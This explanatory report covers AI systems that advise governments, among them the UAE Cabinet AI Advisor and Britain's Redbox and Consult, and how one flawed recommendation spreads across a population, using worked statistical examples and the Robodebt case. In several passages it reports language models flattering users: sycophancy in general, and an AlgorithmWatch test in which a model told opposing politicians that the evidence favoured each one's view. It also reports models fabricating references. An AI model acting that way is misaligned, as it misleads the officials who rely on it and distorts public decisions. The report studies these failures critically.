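# AI advice to governments and how its errors spread

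## What does it mean for an AI system to advise a government, and which governments use one?

AI policy advice is any summary, assessment, forecast or recommendation that people who make or administer public policy get from an AI system and use in their work. Much of it is informal, as when an official or a minister puts a question to a chatbot. Some governments have also given AI systems a formal role in their decisions. On 2 September 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, which analyses the policies and laws on the cabinet's agenda and presents recommendations to ministers.

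Dubai Media Office's official account of that meeting, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, describes 32 specialised AI advisers. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each proposal, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and base their recommendations on "an approved set of inputs and sources". They also follow up on decisions around the clock. According to The National, the system links new topics to past cabinet decisions and makes a final recommendation on each subject. The cabinet also approved a procedure for issuing its own decisions with the Advisor's support, citing continuity and speed. The system uses "agentic" AI, software that works through a chain of tasks towards a goal instead of answering one question at a time.

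The accuracy of the recommendations is not public. The government's announcement stresses the confidentiality of cabinet business and compliance with national cybersecurity standards, as does the fuller Arabic text, Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد يوجه 3 رسائل رئيسية لفرق العمل* (2026). Neither text contains an accuracy test, an error rate, the name of an underlying model, a list of the approved sources or a rule on who may overrule a recommendation. The government may well have run tests without publishing them. The only performance figure in circulation is for drafting speed, and it concerns an earlier project, a Regulatory Intelligence Office that the cabinet set up in April 2025 to use AI in drafting laws. Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System* gives a gain of up to 70 percent, described in one place as the aim and in another as the result. Meanwhile, the government plans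 to extend agentic AI to half of its sectors within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

### Advising, deciding and answering

Suppose a housing ministry wants to lower the maximum rent that a housing benefit covers. An AI system could advise the minister who sets the new ceiling, for instance by forecasting how many tenants will fall behind on their rent. Caseworkers could use a different system to decide individual claims under the ceiling. A tenant could ask a public chatbot how much she will now receive. Britain is developing a chatbot for questions from the public. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes it as a system that retrieves information and then has a language model write the reply.

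Only the forecast for the minister is AI policy advice. If the public chatbot misstates the ceiling, it misleads the tenants who asked, and a caseworker can correct the error. But if the forecast was badly wrong, the ceiling itself may be a mistake, and even a claims system that works perfectly will apply it to every tenant in the country.

An AI system can advise a government without recommending anything. Shortening a minister's speech is not advice, but summarising the evidence on rent ceilings is, because the summary determines what the minister will and won't hear about. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a chatbot's answer leaves things out and presents some views as consensus and others as doubtful before any official has formed an opinion.

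### The advisers and their errors

The chatbots in this field, and most of the newer government tools, run on language models. A developer makes a language model by training a program on a very large body of text to predict how a text is likely to continue, then training it further to reply to requests. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) explains the consequences for officials in lay terms. Because a model produces likely text, its answers usually read well whether or not they are true, and it can answer the same question differently when asked again. It does best on subjects that many people have written about, but it may repeat their mistakes. It also tends to follow the user's lead, even giving the answer the user seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. The resulting errors range from a missing consideration to fabricated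 sources, which have already appeared in official documents.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If an adviser attaches 70% confidence to a hundred claims and about seventy turn out true, the adviser is well calibrated, and a minister can plan for about thirty to be wrong. Ascher worries that language models tend to sound confident whether they are right or wrong, so a minister can learn little about an answer's reliability from its tone.

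Deference means giving weight to an adviser's judgement in place of one's own. Suppose the ministry's analyst expects the new ceiling to push 4,000 households into arrears, and a model forecasts 10,000. She defers completely if she reports 10,000 and partly if she reports 6,000. Either could be sensible, depending on how accurate she and the model have been in similar forecasts. Automation bias is unthinking deference to a machine, in which people accept its output without enough checking or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

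Correlated errors are mistakes that different advisers tend to make on the same questions and in the same direction. If two advisers are each wrong one time in ten and their errors are independent, both are wrong only one time in a hundred, so a second opinion is useful. If both learned from the same texts or come from the same supplier, they may be wrong together almost one time in ten, and their agreement then adds very little evidence that they are right.

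### From prompt to applied rule

Many people handle advice before it affects a tenant. The stages below trace the rent ceiling through a ministry organized roughly like a British one. Other governments arrange these stages differently.

| Stage | Where an AI system can enter | Who should check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An official asks a chatbot what the evidence says about rent ceilings and arrears | The official who typed the question |
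| Briefing | The team uses AI tools to summarise studies, consultation replies and parliamentary debates | Analysts and the team's manager |
| Ministerial submission, the paper that asks the minister to decide | A model writes the first draft, or a checking tool criticises the argument | The official who signs it, then senior officials and the minister |
| Cabinet decision | Ministers consult a system like the UAE's, or a chatbot of their own | Other ministers and their departments |
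| Legal text and guidance | A model proposes wording for the regulation and for caseworkers' instructions | Government lawyers and, if someone sues, the courts |
| Software | Programmers, perhaps with an AI coding tool, build the ceiling into the claims system | Testers, who compare the software with the guidance |

The checks change as advice becomes legal text and then software. Until the cabinet decides, someone can still ask whether the forecast of arrears is sound. After that, lawyers mainly check whether the text is lawful and matches the decision, and testers check whether the software matches the text, so software that correctly applies a mistaken ceiling passes.

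Much therefore depends on the early stages, especially on the official using the tool. One example is Redbox, a chatbot that the British government built for its civil servants. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the chatbot's official transparency record, DSIT's *Redbox*, in April 2025. The record leaves users to judge whether a response answers their question. A footer under each reply reminded them that language models make mistakes. The training programme was still in preparation, although 2,000 people already had access. In the section on model performance, the department wrote that the tool's purpose was to provide access to models, "not to evaluate, improve or rank them". It added that Redbox had passed tests by the team that built it, but did not describe the tests.

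Small experiments by AlgorithmWatch suggest that an official who checks a model's advice conscientiously may still miss its slant. The researchers played a policy analyst preparing for a parliamentary hearing in Germany and had a model reply to two emails about AI regulation. One came from the office of a centre-left politician who feared that big firms would entrench their power, the other from the office of a centre-right politician who feared the costs of compliance. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported and how uncertain it was. The model told the centre-left office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the centre-right office that it favoured caution about regulation, both times with medium confidence. In another test the researchers kept the wording of an argument for nuclear power and changed only its supposed source. The model rated the argument's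 strength at 0.78 out of 1 when it came from a university institute and at 0.58 when it came from a foundation that usually opposes nuclear power, though many people would find it more convincing coming from an opponent. AlgorithmWatch did not measure how often such shifts happen, and in some comparable cases it found none. But an official who checked either email reply for false statements could have found nothing to correct, because the slant shows only when the two replies are compared.

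The best documented tool at the briefing stage is Consult, which sorts replies to public consultations into themes. It was built by the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), the government team that also built Redbox. In the largest of the evaluations collected in i.AI's *Insights*, 125 reviewers went through more than 85,000 responses to a consultation on health and disability benefits. They left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of the responses and spent 19 seconds on each. The team takes this as evidence that Consult is accurate and fast, but automation bias could produce the same result, since the reviewers were judging a suggestion already on the screen. An evaluation with the Scottish government is better evidence on this point, because expert reviewers also went through each of more than 2,000 responses by hand as a benchmark. It found that Consult made little difference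 to the overall ranking of themes.

Britain's Department for Business and Trade has a tool that checks drafts of ministerial submissions. In *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) quote a policy adviser who valued it as "an independent pair of eyes". They also stress that an official who puts an AI summary into a submission is responsible for it under her own name. This helps only if she can answer for the content. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* describes the usual safeguard, in which senior officials and ministers bring out the trade-offs by asking the author why she reached her conclusion. If a model wrote the first draft and ranked lower public spending above secure tenancies without making this explicit, and the author never noticed, questioning her will not bring out that trade-off.

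For the legal text, Ascher proposes that officials not use a model's output where checking it would take as much effort as doing the work themselves. A lawyer can verify that a draft rule fits one named court decision, but she cannot easily verify model output stating that the rule fits all of them.

### Who uses AI advice, and how anyone knows

Announcements are the easiest evidence of government AI use to find, but they are the least informative about how governments use it in practice. The largest-scale announcements come from the United States. According to Ascher, the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, proposed in 2025 to use a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. In 2026 the Department of Transportation was reportedly planning to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules, and the Treasury has reported a tool that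 identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. These are mostly plans, and Ascher thinks that any proposal to automate most of such work deserves "extreme skepticism". Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has said in a speech that he tried an AI tool on a pension bill and found its suggestions astonishing, "even down to specific wording", but he did not name the tool.

Britain has published far more about its tool, Redbox, which let civil servants query models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about documents too sensitive for a public chatbot. In February 2025 it had about 2,000 users in the Cabinet Office, the prime minister's office and the science department, and it processed 7,000 documents that month. By the time Redbox ended, it had reached more than 6,000 users, 150,000 chats and 1.3 million messages, according to i.AI's *Building better government*. That is about 25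 chats per user over the tool's life, so many users are unlikely to have consulted it every day. The totals include editing as well as advice, and the government has not published a breakdown.

i.AI announced Redbox's retirement in October 2025, because commercial products such as Microsoft's Copilot and Gemini had become widely available in government. In May 2026 a minister's letter, which Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports, listed Redbox among several closed pilots and kept Consult going. Civil servants did not stop using language models. AlgorithmWatch found that the Cabinet Office was moving to Gemini and that the Ministry of Justice had arranged ChatGPT for 2,500 staff, while the business department turned its own version of Redbox into DBT Assist. Political pressure now runs towards more use. Koopman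 (2026), in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don't thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*, reported in October that the AI minister had ordered changes to guidance that urged officials to limit their use of AI.

Other governments have similar tools. Switzerland has tested GovGPT, which runs on an open model from Meta, and the German states of Baden-Württemberg and Hamburg have their own assistants. Singapore offers its officials Pair Chat for research and drafting, and Ideathon for generating ideas.

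Officials' informal use of chatbots is poorly documented. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Anthropic's Claude, to structure his thoughts. He said he speaks his unsorted ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats the process, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had so far used no AI chatbots in his role as minister. The two statements are consistent only if using chatbots to think about his portfolio counts as private activity. In Britain, New Scientist obtained seven ChatGPT prompts written by the then technology secretary, Peter Kyle, including one asking why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later, broader requests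 as "vexatious".

Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister at the time, spoke openly about using AI for advice. Jacobs, in *Swedish prime minister admits to using AI chatbots for insight*, reports that he often turned to ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, asking how others had handled a question and whether his side should "think the complete opposite". His press secretary told the Swedish press that he entered nothing security-sensitive (Euronews, 2025), which addressed the worry about leaks but not whether the second opinions were any good.

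Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Edinburgh Napier University measured AI use in Swedish parliamentary motions. They trained a detector on motions from before the chatbot era, paired with versions that a chatbot had rewritten from summaries. Chalmers's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reports that 9.4% of motions in the 2025–26 session contained at least one AI-assisted paragraph, up from 1.7% three years earlier. No member had disclosed this. The detector raised one false alarm on motions from 2021, which predate today's chatbots. That test doesn't measure how many AI-assisted motions the detector misses, so the true share could be higher. The researchers also found 243 motions with AI-assisted content in the British parliament, according to Edinburgh Napier University. Because the detector registers only style, it can't distinguish a member who had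 a chatbot polish her own proposal from one who took policy advice by asking it what to propose.

### The case for taking the advice

Governments most often argue for AI advice on the grounds of speed, and this argument has the most figures behind it. More than 20,000 British civil servants tried an AI assistant for three months, and Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks* reports a saving of nearly two weeks per person per year. Microsoft sells such assistants, and the hours saved don't show whether the drafts improved. The figures for consultations are more concrete. i.AI estimates that central government receives about 23 million individual answers to consultation questions a year, and that reading them by hand would take 75,000 working days and cost £20 million. In a ministry without enough staff time, some answers may go unread unless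 a machine summarises them.

A language model with access to parliamentary transcripts and British law can also search both in seconds, while an official with a week to prepare a submission will search only a small part of either. Parliament adds 500 pages of transcripts to its record every day, and British law runs to some 1.5 million sections. The Institute for Government sees a benefit for ministers as well, who could learn a subject quickly and challenge their officials better, though it fears that some will instead grow attached to superficial talking points. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026), who directed i.AI during Redbox's early days, also argues for using the new tools.

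Administrations with few experts ought to gain the most from AI advice. A small country's housing ministry may employ nobody who has studied rent arrears, and a model can give it a passable survey of the research within minutes. Ascher expects something similar in Washington, where the next administration may have a great deal to do and far fewer people to do it. But wrong answers tend to sound plausible, and it takes knowledge of the field to spot them, so the ministries that most need such a survey are also the least likely to notice its errors. The Institute for Government describes a slower problem that also affects large administrations: junior officials have traditionally become experts by gathering and summarising evidence, which they can now hand to a model. It suggests reserving some of those tasks for them, even if that is less efficient, while the civil service tries out other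 ways to train the people who will have to check the models' answers.

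## How does one wrong recommendation harm a whole population?

If a minister sets a rent ceiling based on a wrong forecast, four factors determine how much damage follows. Reach is the number of people one decision applies to. Correlation determines whether the mistakes of separate decision-makers offset each other or add up. Accumulation means that the harm grows until someone notices and fixes the mistake. Compounding occurs when one error makes later errors more likely or larger, for instance because a mistaken policy distorts the statistics officials use to review it.

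The four don't always occur together. A rent ceiling that is far too low affects every tenant on the day it takes effect, but if the ministry raises it a month later, little harm accumulates and probably nothing compounds. A slightly low ceiling that stays in force for ten years may do more damage.

### A thousand caseworkers or one rule

Suppose a million people claim housing benefit and 1,000 caseworkers decide 1,000 claims each. On average, the caseworkers get 10% of claims wrong. Their individual error rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so roughly two thirds of them fall between 5% and 15%. How far might the national error rate stray from 10%?

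That depends on the correlation between the caseworkers' error rates, written ρ. It is 0 if one caseworker's error rate gives no clue to another's, and 1 if all the rates rise and fall together. Let σ be the standard deviation of one caseworker's rate and N the number of caseworkers. The variance of their average combines N individual variances, each σ², with N(N − 1) covariances between pairs, each ρσ². Adding these up and dividing by N² gives:

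variance of the overall error rate = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

The first term in the brackets shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same however many caseworkers the ministry hires. The square root of the result is the typical swing in the national error rate.

| How the caseworkers' error rates are related | Typical swing in the national rate | Claimants this represents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 0.16 points | 1,600 |
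| Weakly correlated, perhaps through a shared training course (ρ = 0.2) | 2.2 points | 22,400 |
| Identical, because all apply one shared rule (ρ = 1) | 5 points | 50,000 |

Even the weak correlation makes the swing 14 times as large as it would be under independence, and hiring 10,000 caseworkers instead of 1,000 would barely reduce it. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many institutions rely on the same model or on models that behave alike, can raise ρ without anyone deciding to centralise. If twenty cities each set their own rent ceiling after asking the same chatbot, their decisions may all reflect a single judgement. Using different companies' models helps less than one might hope, because those models also share some mistakes.

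Correlation doesn't change the expected number of wrong decisions, which is 100,000 in every row of the table. A shared rule is as likely to be 5 points better than the average caseworker as 5 points worse. The danger is in the bad outcomes, because institutions can usually handle only so many errors. Suppose the appeals tribunal can rehear 120,000 cases. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the tribunal will almost never run out of capacity. The chance that it does is nearly one in five with ρ = 0.2 and about one in three with a shared rule.

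Whether shared behaviour helps or harms also depends on the information that everyone shares. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use the same variance formula for groups of AI agents and call the part that never shrinks a floor. They simulated a market in a single asset, with language models as some or all of the traders. When the models received a sound estimate of the asset's true value, the price stayed closer to that value as the proportion of models among the traders rose. In another version, every model also received eight false comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were models, the price then strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did when traders bought and sold at random. The simulated market was much simplified, and Ross and colleagues leave open whether other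 fields behave the same way. For a government, the equivalent of the false comments would be a mistaken statistic in a source that every ministry's model uses.

### Reviewers who miss the same mistake

If an analyst, a senior official and the minister review a submission independently and each catches 60% of errors, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of errors get past all three. If they all read the same AI summary instead of the underlying studies, up to 40% can get through, because in the worst case all three miss the same errors.

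Partial dependence among reviewers can bring the result close to that worst case. Suppose the summary leaves out the evidence needed to spot one error in three, and each reviewer catches nine in ten of the remaining errors. Each reviewer still catches 60% of all errors, so she looks as good as before. But the three together miss slightly more than 33%, and a hundred reviewers would do hardly any better, because none of them can see what the summary omits.

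Scientific publishing shows, on a large scale, how several layers of checks can miss the same errors. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for cited works that don't exist. They estimated AI fabrication from the rise in untraceable titles since chatbots arrived, which gave 146,932 fabricated references for 2025 in the four collections they studied. Moderators at the preprint server arXiv let through 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted there. In a separate comparison of biology preprints with their later journal versions, 85.3% of the fabrications survived editing and peer review.

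These reviewers missed the same kind of error even though they weren't reading a common AI summary. arXiv's moderators don't systematically audit reference lists, and peer reviewers usually concentrate on methods and arguments. Most of the affected papers also contained only a few fabrications among many real references, which made them hard to notice. A senior official reading a ministerial submission for political risk would have the same trouble spotting one invented study among thirty real ones.

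### Harm while nobody notices

Suppose the mistaken rule causes 20,000 wrong decisions a year. If nobody stops it for four years, 80,000 people will have received a wrong decision because of one government mistake. If each year's errors also raise the next year's by 20%, the yearly figures are 20,000, 24,000, 28,800 and 34,560, for a total of about 107,000. Over ten years, the total is 200,000 without this growth and about 519,000 with it.

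In the first few years, though, the delay in finding the error matters more than its growth. Stopping the growth would reduce the four-year total from 107,000 to 80,000, while finding the growing error after two years instead of four would reduce it to 44,000.

Governments are likely to be slow to correct an error when the harm looks like ordinary misfortune. A tenant who falls behind on her rent may blame herself or her landlord, and she cannot know that thousands of others are in arrears for the same reason. The error is even harder to notice when the same ceiling applies everywhere, because there is no neighbouring district with a different ceiling for comparison. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, ran for years while wrongly demanding money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. Ending the rule prevents new cases, but the government must also reopen old files to help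 the people already harmed.

### Policies that change the evidence about them

One possible cause of the 20% growth in that example is that a policy alters the data officials use to judge it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank considers an applicant risky and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

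A small model of a biased coin applies equally well to an employment service. Suppose that 60% of one group of jobseekers and 40% of another would find work within a year if the service treated them alike. A model trained on past records forecasts these same rates. Advisers then spend more time on people with good prospects. Each point a forecast is above 50% adds 0.3 points to the rate the group would have under equal treatment, and each point below 50% subtracts 0.3. Now 63% and 37% find work. The service retrains the model on the new records, the forecasts become 63% and 37%, and the results move to 63.9% and 36.1%. After a few more rounds, the forecasts and results settle at about 64.3% and 35.7%.

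If a group starts d points from 50% and each one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by ε points, the process ends d/(1 − ε) points from 50%. Here that is 10/0.7 ≈ 14.3 points, so the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to almost 29. Yet the model is now perfectly calibrated, so an auditor who compares its forecasts with the results will find nothing wrong.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting point performatively stable. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the work that followed, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare it to an echo chamber, because the data collected there give no reason to change the model even if a better one exists. They also point out that a forecaster can reduce her errors by steering people as well as by learning about them. In the employment example, exaggerated forecasts of 75% and 25% would have a slightly lower squared error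 than the calibrated ones, because they would push the groups' results further from fifty-fifty, which would make them easier to predict.

Retraining doesn't always settle. If each one-point change in the forecast moved the outcome by a full point, the two groups would drift apart until the model gave one a 100% chance and the other 0%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error meets certain technical conditions. If any condition fails, it may never settle.

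In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economists could not forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone, because an authoritative forecast changes the activity it describes. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954 by showing that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and both lie between 0 and 1, at least one forecast will come true after publication. But a forecast that comes true in this way may still have led to a bad policy. Conversely, a model might forecast 10,000 tenants in arrears, the ministry might set up a hardship fund in response, and only 4,000 might fall behind. The forecast then looks badly wrong, although the warning may have been right and useful.

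Predictive policing is the best-studied case of such a loop in public administration. The software sends officers to areas with many recorded crimes, and the crimes they record there are fed back into the software. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. One officer patrols two areas. Each day she draws a ball to decide where to go, and if she finds a crime, she adds another ball of that area's colour. If she has a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to one area and an 11% chance in the other, the second area should receive slightly more than half the patrols. In the long run it receives all of them. When the two crime rates are equal, the long-run split depends on chance and on the number of balls each area started with, so the patrols need not even out over time.

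Crimes that residents report weaken the loop considerably, because they enter the records no matter where officers patrol. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally and the reports reflect true crime rates, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives the second area 53.6% of patrols, compared with a fair share of 52.4%. They also found that when patrols are the only source of data, police can correct the model by discarding a larger share of discoveries from the areas that officers visit more often. If an area gets 90% of the patrols, police would discard 90% of the crimes that patrols discover there and 10% of those found in the other area. This works only if reported and discovered crimes follow true crime rates, which they often don't.

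There is less evidence from actual policing. A randomised trial in Los Angeles, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared days when software chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did, and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. This counts against an immediate bias but doesn't settle the question of feedback. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial did not look at where police would concentrate after long use. Their own 300-day simulation of Baltimore compared predictive software with hot spots policing, an older method that uses simpler statistics. Both produced feedback loops. The software was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, and in some runs the extra patrols went to White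 neighbourhoods, contrary to what earlier studies of other cities would suggest. Runaway feedback has been proven in models and reproduced in simulations, but its size in practice remains uncertain.

For AI policy advice, the feedback loop is a conjecture. Any feedback would come through the statistics and evaluations that go into later briefings, since nobody retrains a minister's chatbot every night on the results of her decisions. If the employment service neglects a group for five years, the next briefing will correctly show that few people in that group find work, and a model may then recommend spending even less on them.

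### Official text that becomes a source

Errors can also spread through documents. Suppose the ministry publishes its briefing on rent ceilings, which cites a study that a model invented. A researcher copies the reference, another government's chatbot finds her paper in a web search, and an official who checks the claim finds two documents citing a study that never took place. The ministry's name may also give the claim more weight, since the model in AlgorithmWatch's nuclear power test rated the same argument differently depending on its supposed source.

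Parts of this chain have occurred in academic publishing. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, by the librarian aarontay, describes a non-existent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. The free version of ChatGPT described the paper as real and gave a journal's web page as proof, but that page only cited the same fake paper. A stronger, paid version recognised the fake some of the time. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the false citations probably began with human carelessness. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Digital Humanities Now, 2026), a scholar named Williamson follows the citations of an article he never wrote.

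The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that fabricated references in biomedical papers rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first weeks of 2026. Maxim Topaz, whose team found more than 4,000 of them, said in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that this contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better". Retraction Watch had earlier found fabricated references in the work of a policy institution too, with at least 14 in a World Bank paper on obesity.

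Future models may also learn these errors in training, but this is disputed. *GhostCite* (2026) warns that models trained on contaminated papers may reproduce the fabrications and amplify them from one generation to the next. aarontay thinks this is unlikely, because any one false reference makes up a tiny fraction of the training text, and notes that nobody seems to have tested it. There is stronger support for the view that errors spread through web search, because a search needs to find only one page that repeats the error.

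Search tools that draw on a curated database can largely prevent invented references. A closed list of approved sources, like the one behind the UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor, should offer similar protection. It offers less protection against a wrong figure in a genuine official report, because the list is likely to include such reports. None of these studies traces an error from one government's AI-assisted report to another government's decision, so the complete loop is still a conjecture for policy advice.

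### Reversal costs and lost skills

A mistake often becomes more expensive to admit the longer it lasts. If each wrong decision deprives a claimant of £2,000, correcting the decisions costs £40 million after one year and £160 million after four, before any interest or legal fees. By then landlords have adjusted their rents, tenants have moved, and programmers have built other rules on top of the mistaken one. The minister who would have to ask for the money may not have made the mistake, but she will take the blame for the bill.

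So far the error has only accumulated. It compounds if the growing losses lead officials to demand stronger evidence before they act, to commission another review instead of a correction, or to base the next policy on the old figures because they have already defended those figures in parliament. This is plausible, but for AI advice it is an inference from how organisations tend to behave.

Relying on AI may also make the people who check its advice worse at catching errors. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) warns that policymakers who leave research, analysis and drafting to models may lose some of their own ability to do these things, as individuals and as institutions. If, for example, each analyst's chance of catching an error fell from 60% to 40% over several years, three independent analysts would let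 through 21.6% of errors instead of 6.4%, even if the model had not become any worse. The Institute for Government's point concerns how junior officials learn, but experienced officials could lose their skills too.

Fourie and colleagues present this as a risk but do not measure it among policymakers. They also worry that an administration may come to rely on systems it does not control, because suppliers often switch AI tools on by default and can change the terms without notice. They advise institutions to keep the capacity to do the work without the model. That capacity costs money every year but helps only when the model is wrong or unavailable, so it is easy to cut from a budget.

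### The case for a single rule

Caseworkers who rely on their own judgement treat similar people differently, and a single rule puts an end to that. This is the best argument for centralising, and it has a simple mathematical form. Statisticians often measure inaccuracy by the mean squared error, the average of the squared mistakes, which has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the average error, and variance measures the scatter around it. Suppose caseworkers underpay claimants by an average of £10 a month, with a standard deviation of £30 between caseworkers. Their mean squared error is 10² + 30² = 1,000. A rule that underpays everyone by £20 has twice the bias but no scatter, so its mean squared error is 400. By this measure, the individual claimant is better off under the rule, and would be until its bias reached about £32.

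Across a million claimants, however, the rule underpays by £20 million a month in total, while the caseworkers underpay by about £10 million because their individual deviations cancel out. In this example, centralising therefore improves the typical decision but increases the total underpayment. The ministry should prefer the rule if the harm consists of severe individual underpayments, such as those that lead to eviction, and the caseworkers if it consists of reduced demand in local economies.

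The noise argument supports AI policy advice only where a common model replaces many separate judgements, as when twenty cities use one to set their rent ceilings instead of relying on instinct. A national rent ceiling is already a single number, so a minister who takes it from a model instead of from her analysts doesn't reduce any variation between judgements. She gains only if the model's forecast is more accurate than theirs.

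Another advantage of a single rule is that a government can find its error once and correct it for everyone. An auditor who examines 1,000 past claims can usually estimate the rule's error rate to within about two percentage points, and she then knows which text to change. If 1,000 caseworkers had each decided one of those claims, she could estimate the national error rate equally well but could not tell whom to retrain. This ease of correction can outweigh a higher error rate. Over four years, a rule that causes 20,000 wrong decisions a year does less harm than scattered mistakes that affect 10,000 people a year and never get fixed, provided that the government corrects the rule in less than two years.

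Such an audit works for benefit claims because the auditor can look up what each claimant was entitled to. She cannot check the ceiling itself this way, because the number of tenants it pushes into arrears is known only after the policy takes effect. Even then, she has to estimate how many would have fallen behind without it.

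## What happened when public agencies applied a flawed algorithm to everyone?

Between 2013 and 2020, four public agencies each applied a faulty calculation to very large numbers of people. Australia's welfare administration used one to raise debts, the Dutch tax authority to choose families for fraud checks, Michigan's unemployment agency to accuse claimants of fraud, and England's exam regulator to award grades. The calculations fed into decisions about individuals, and none involved a language model, so they bear on AI policy advice only by analogy. But courts, auditors and public inquiries later examined the cases in unusual detail, including who knew about the errors and when.

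### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. An Australian benefit depends on what the recipient earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed what employers had paid her over a year. Using a method called income averaging, the scheme spread that income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported at the time.

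Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefit. Averaging assigns her $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. If the benefit ignores the first $100 of fortnightly earnings and falls by 50 cents for each dollar above that (a simplified version of the real rules), the calculation gives:

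false debt = 13 × 0.50 × ($1,000 − $100) = $5,850

She owes nothing. If she had earned a steady $1,000 in all 26 fortnights and reported none of it, the same sum would have been correct. Averaging can also miss real debts. Someone who receives the benefit all year and earns $200 in every second fortnight should lose $50 in each of those 13 fortnights, or $650 in total. If they report none of those earnings, averaging gives them an income of $100 a fortnight, which is too low to reduce the benefit, so the overpayment goes undetected.

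The method therefore fails for people with irregular work, who are common among benefit recipients. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the public inquiry into the scheme, adds in Austaxpolicy that the method suits students especially badly, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme started. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes an internal analysis from 2014 in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand.

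Officials had seldom used averaging before, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that her income had been regular. Under Robodebt, anyone who did not explain the discrepancy got a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how this reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to produce payslips and bank statements to refute the department's figure, but the letters did not explain where it came from and for some periods gave no telephone number. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond to the department, far above the rate assumed in the budget. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot but never sent it to the department's head.

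In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest compensation settlement, said the government had unlawfully raised debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. The government collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them by cutting their benefits, seizing tax refunds or taking money from bank accounts. The University of Sydney (2023) gives a similar sum but a higher count of 526,000 people.

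### Five years of legal warnings

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme existed. Lawyers at Social Services, a separate department responsible for benefits law, advised that a debt derived from averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. LSJ, a legal magazine, reports that the inquiry found no evidence that Human Services received this advice at the time. But by January 2015, Social Services had told Human Services that the plan would need a change in the law. Human Services officials responded by removing the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from the draft brief to ministers.

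Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, signed the final version on 20 February 2015. It still mentioned that the law would have to change, but did not clearly explain why. By 3 March, the plan had become a budget proposal which stated that no legislation was necessary. The proposal did not mention averaging, and it said officials would assess income and calculate overpayments as before. The cabinet approved it as part of a package that was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

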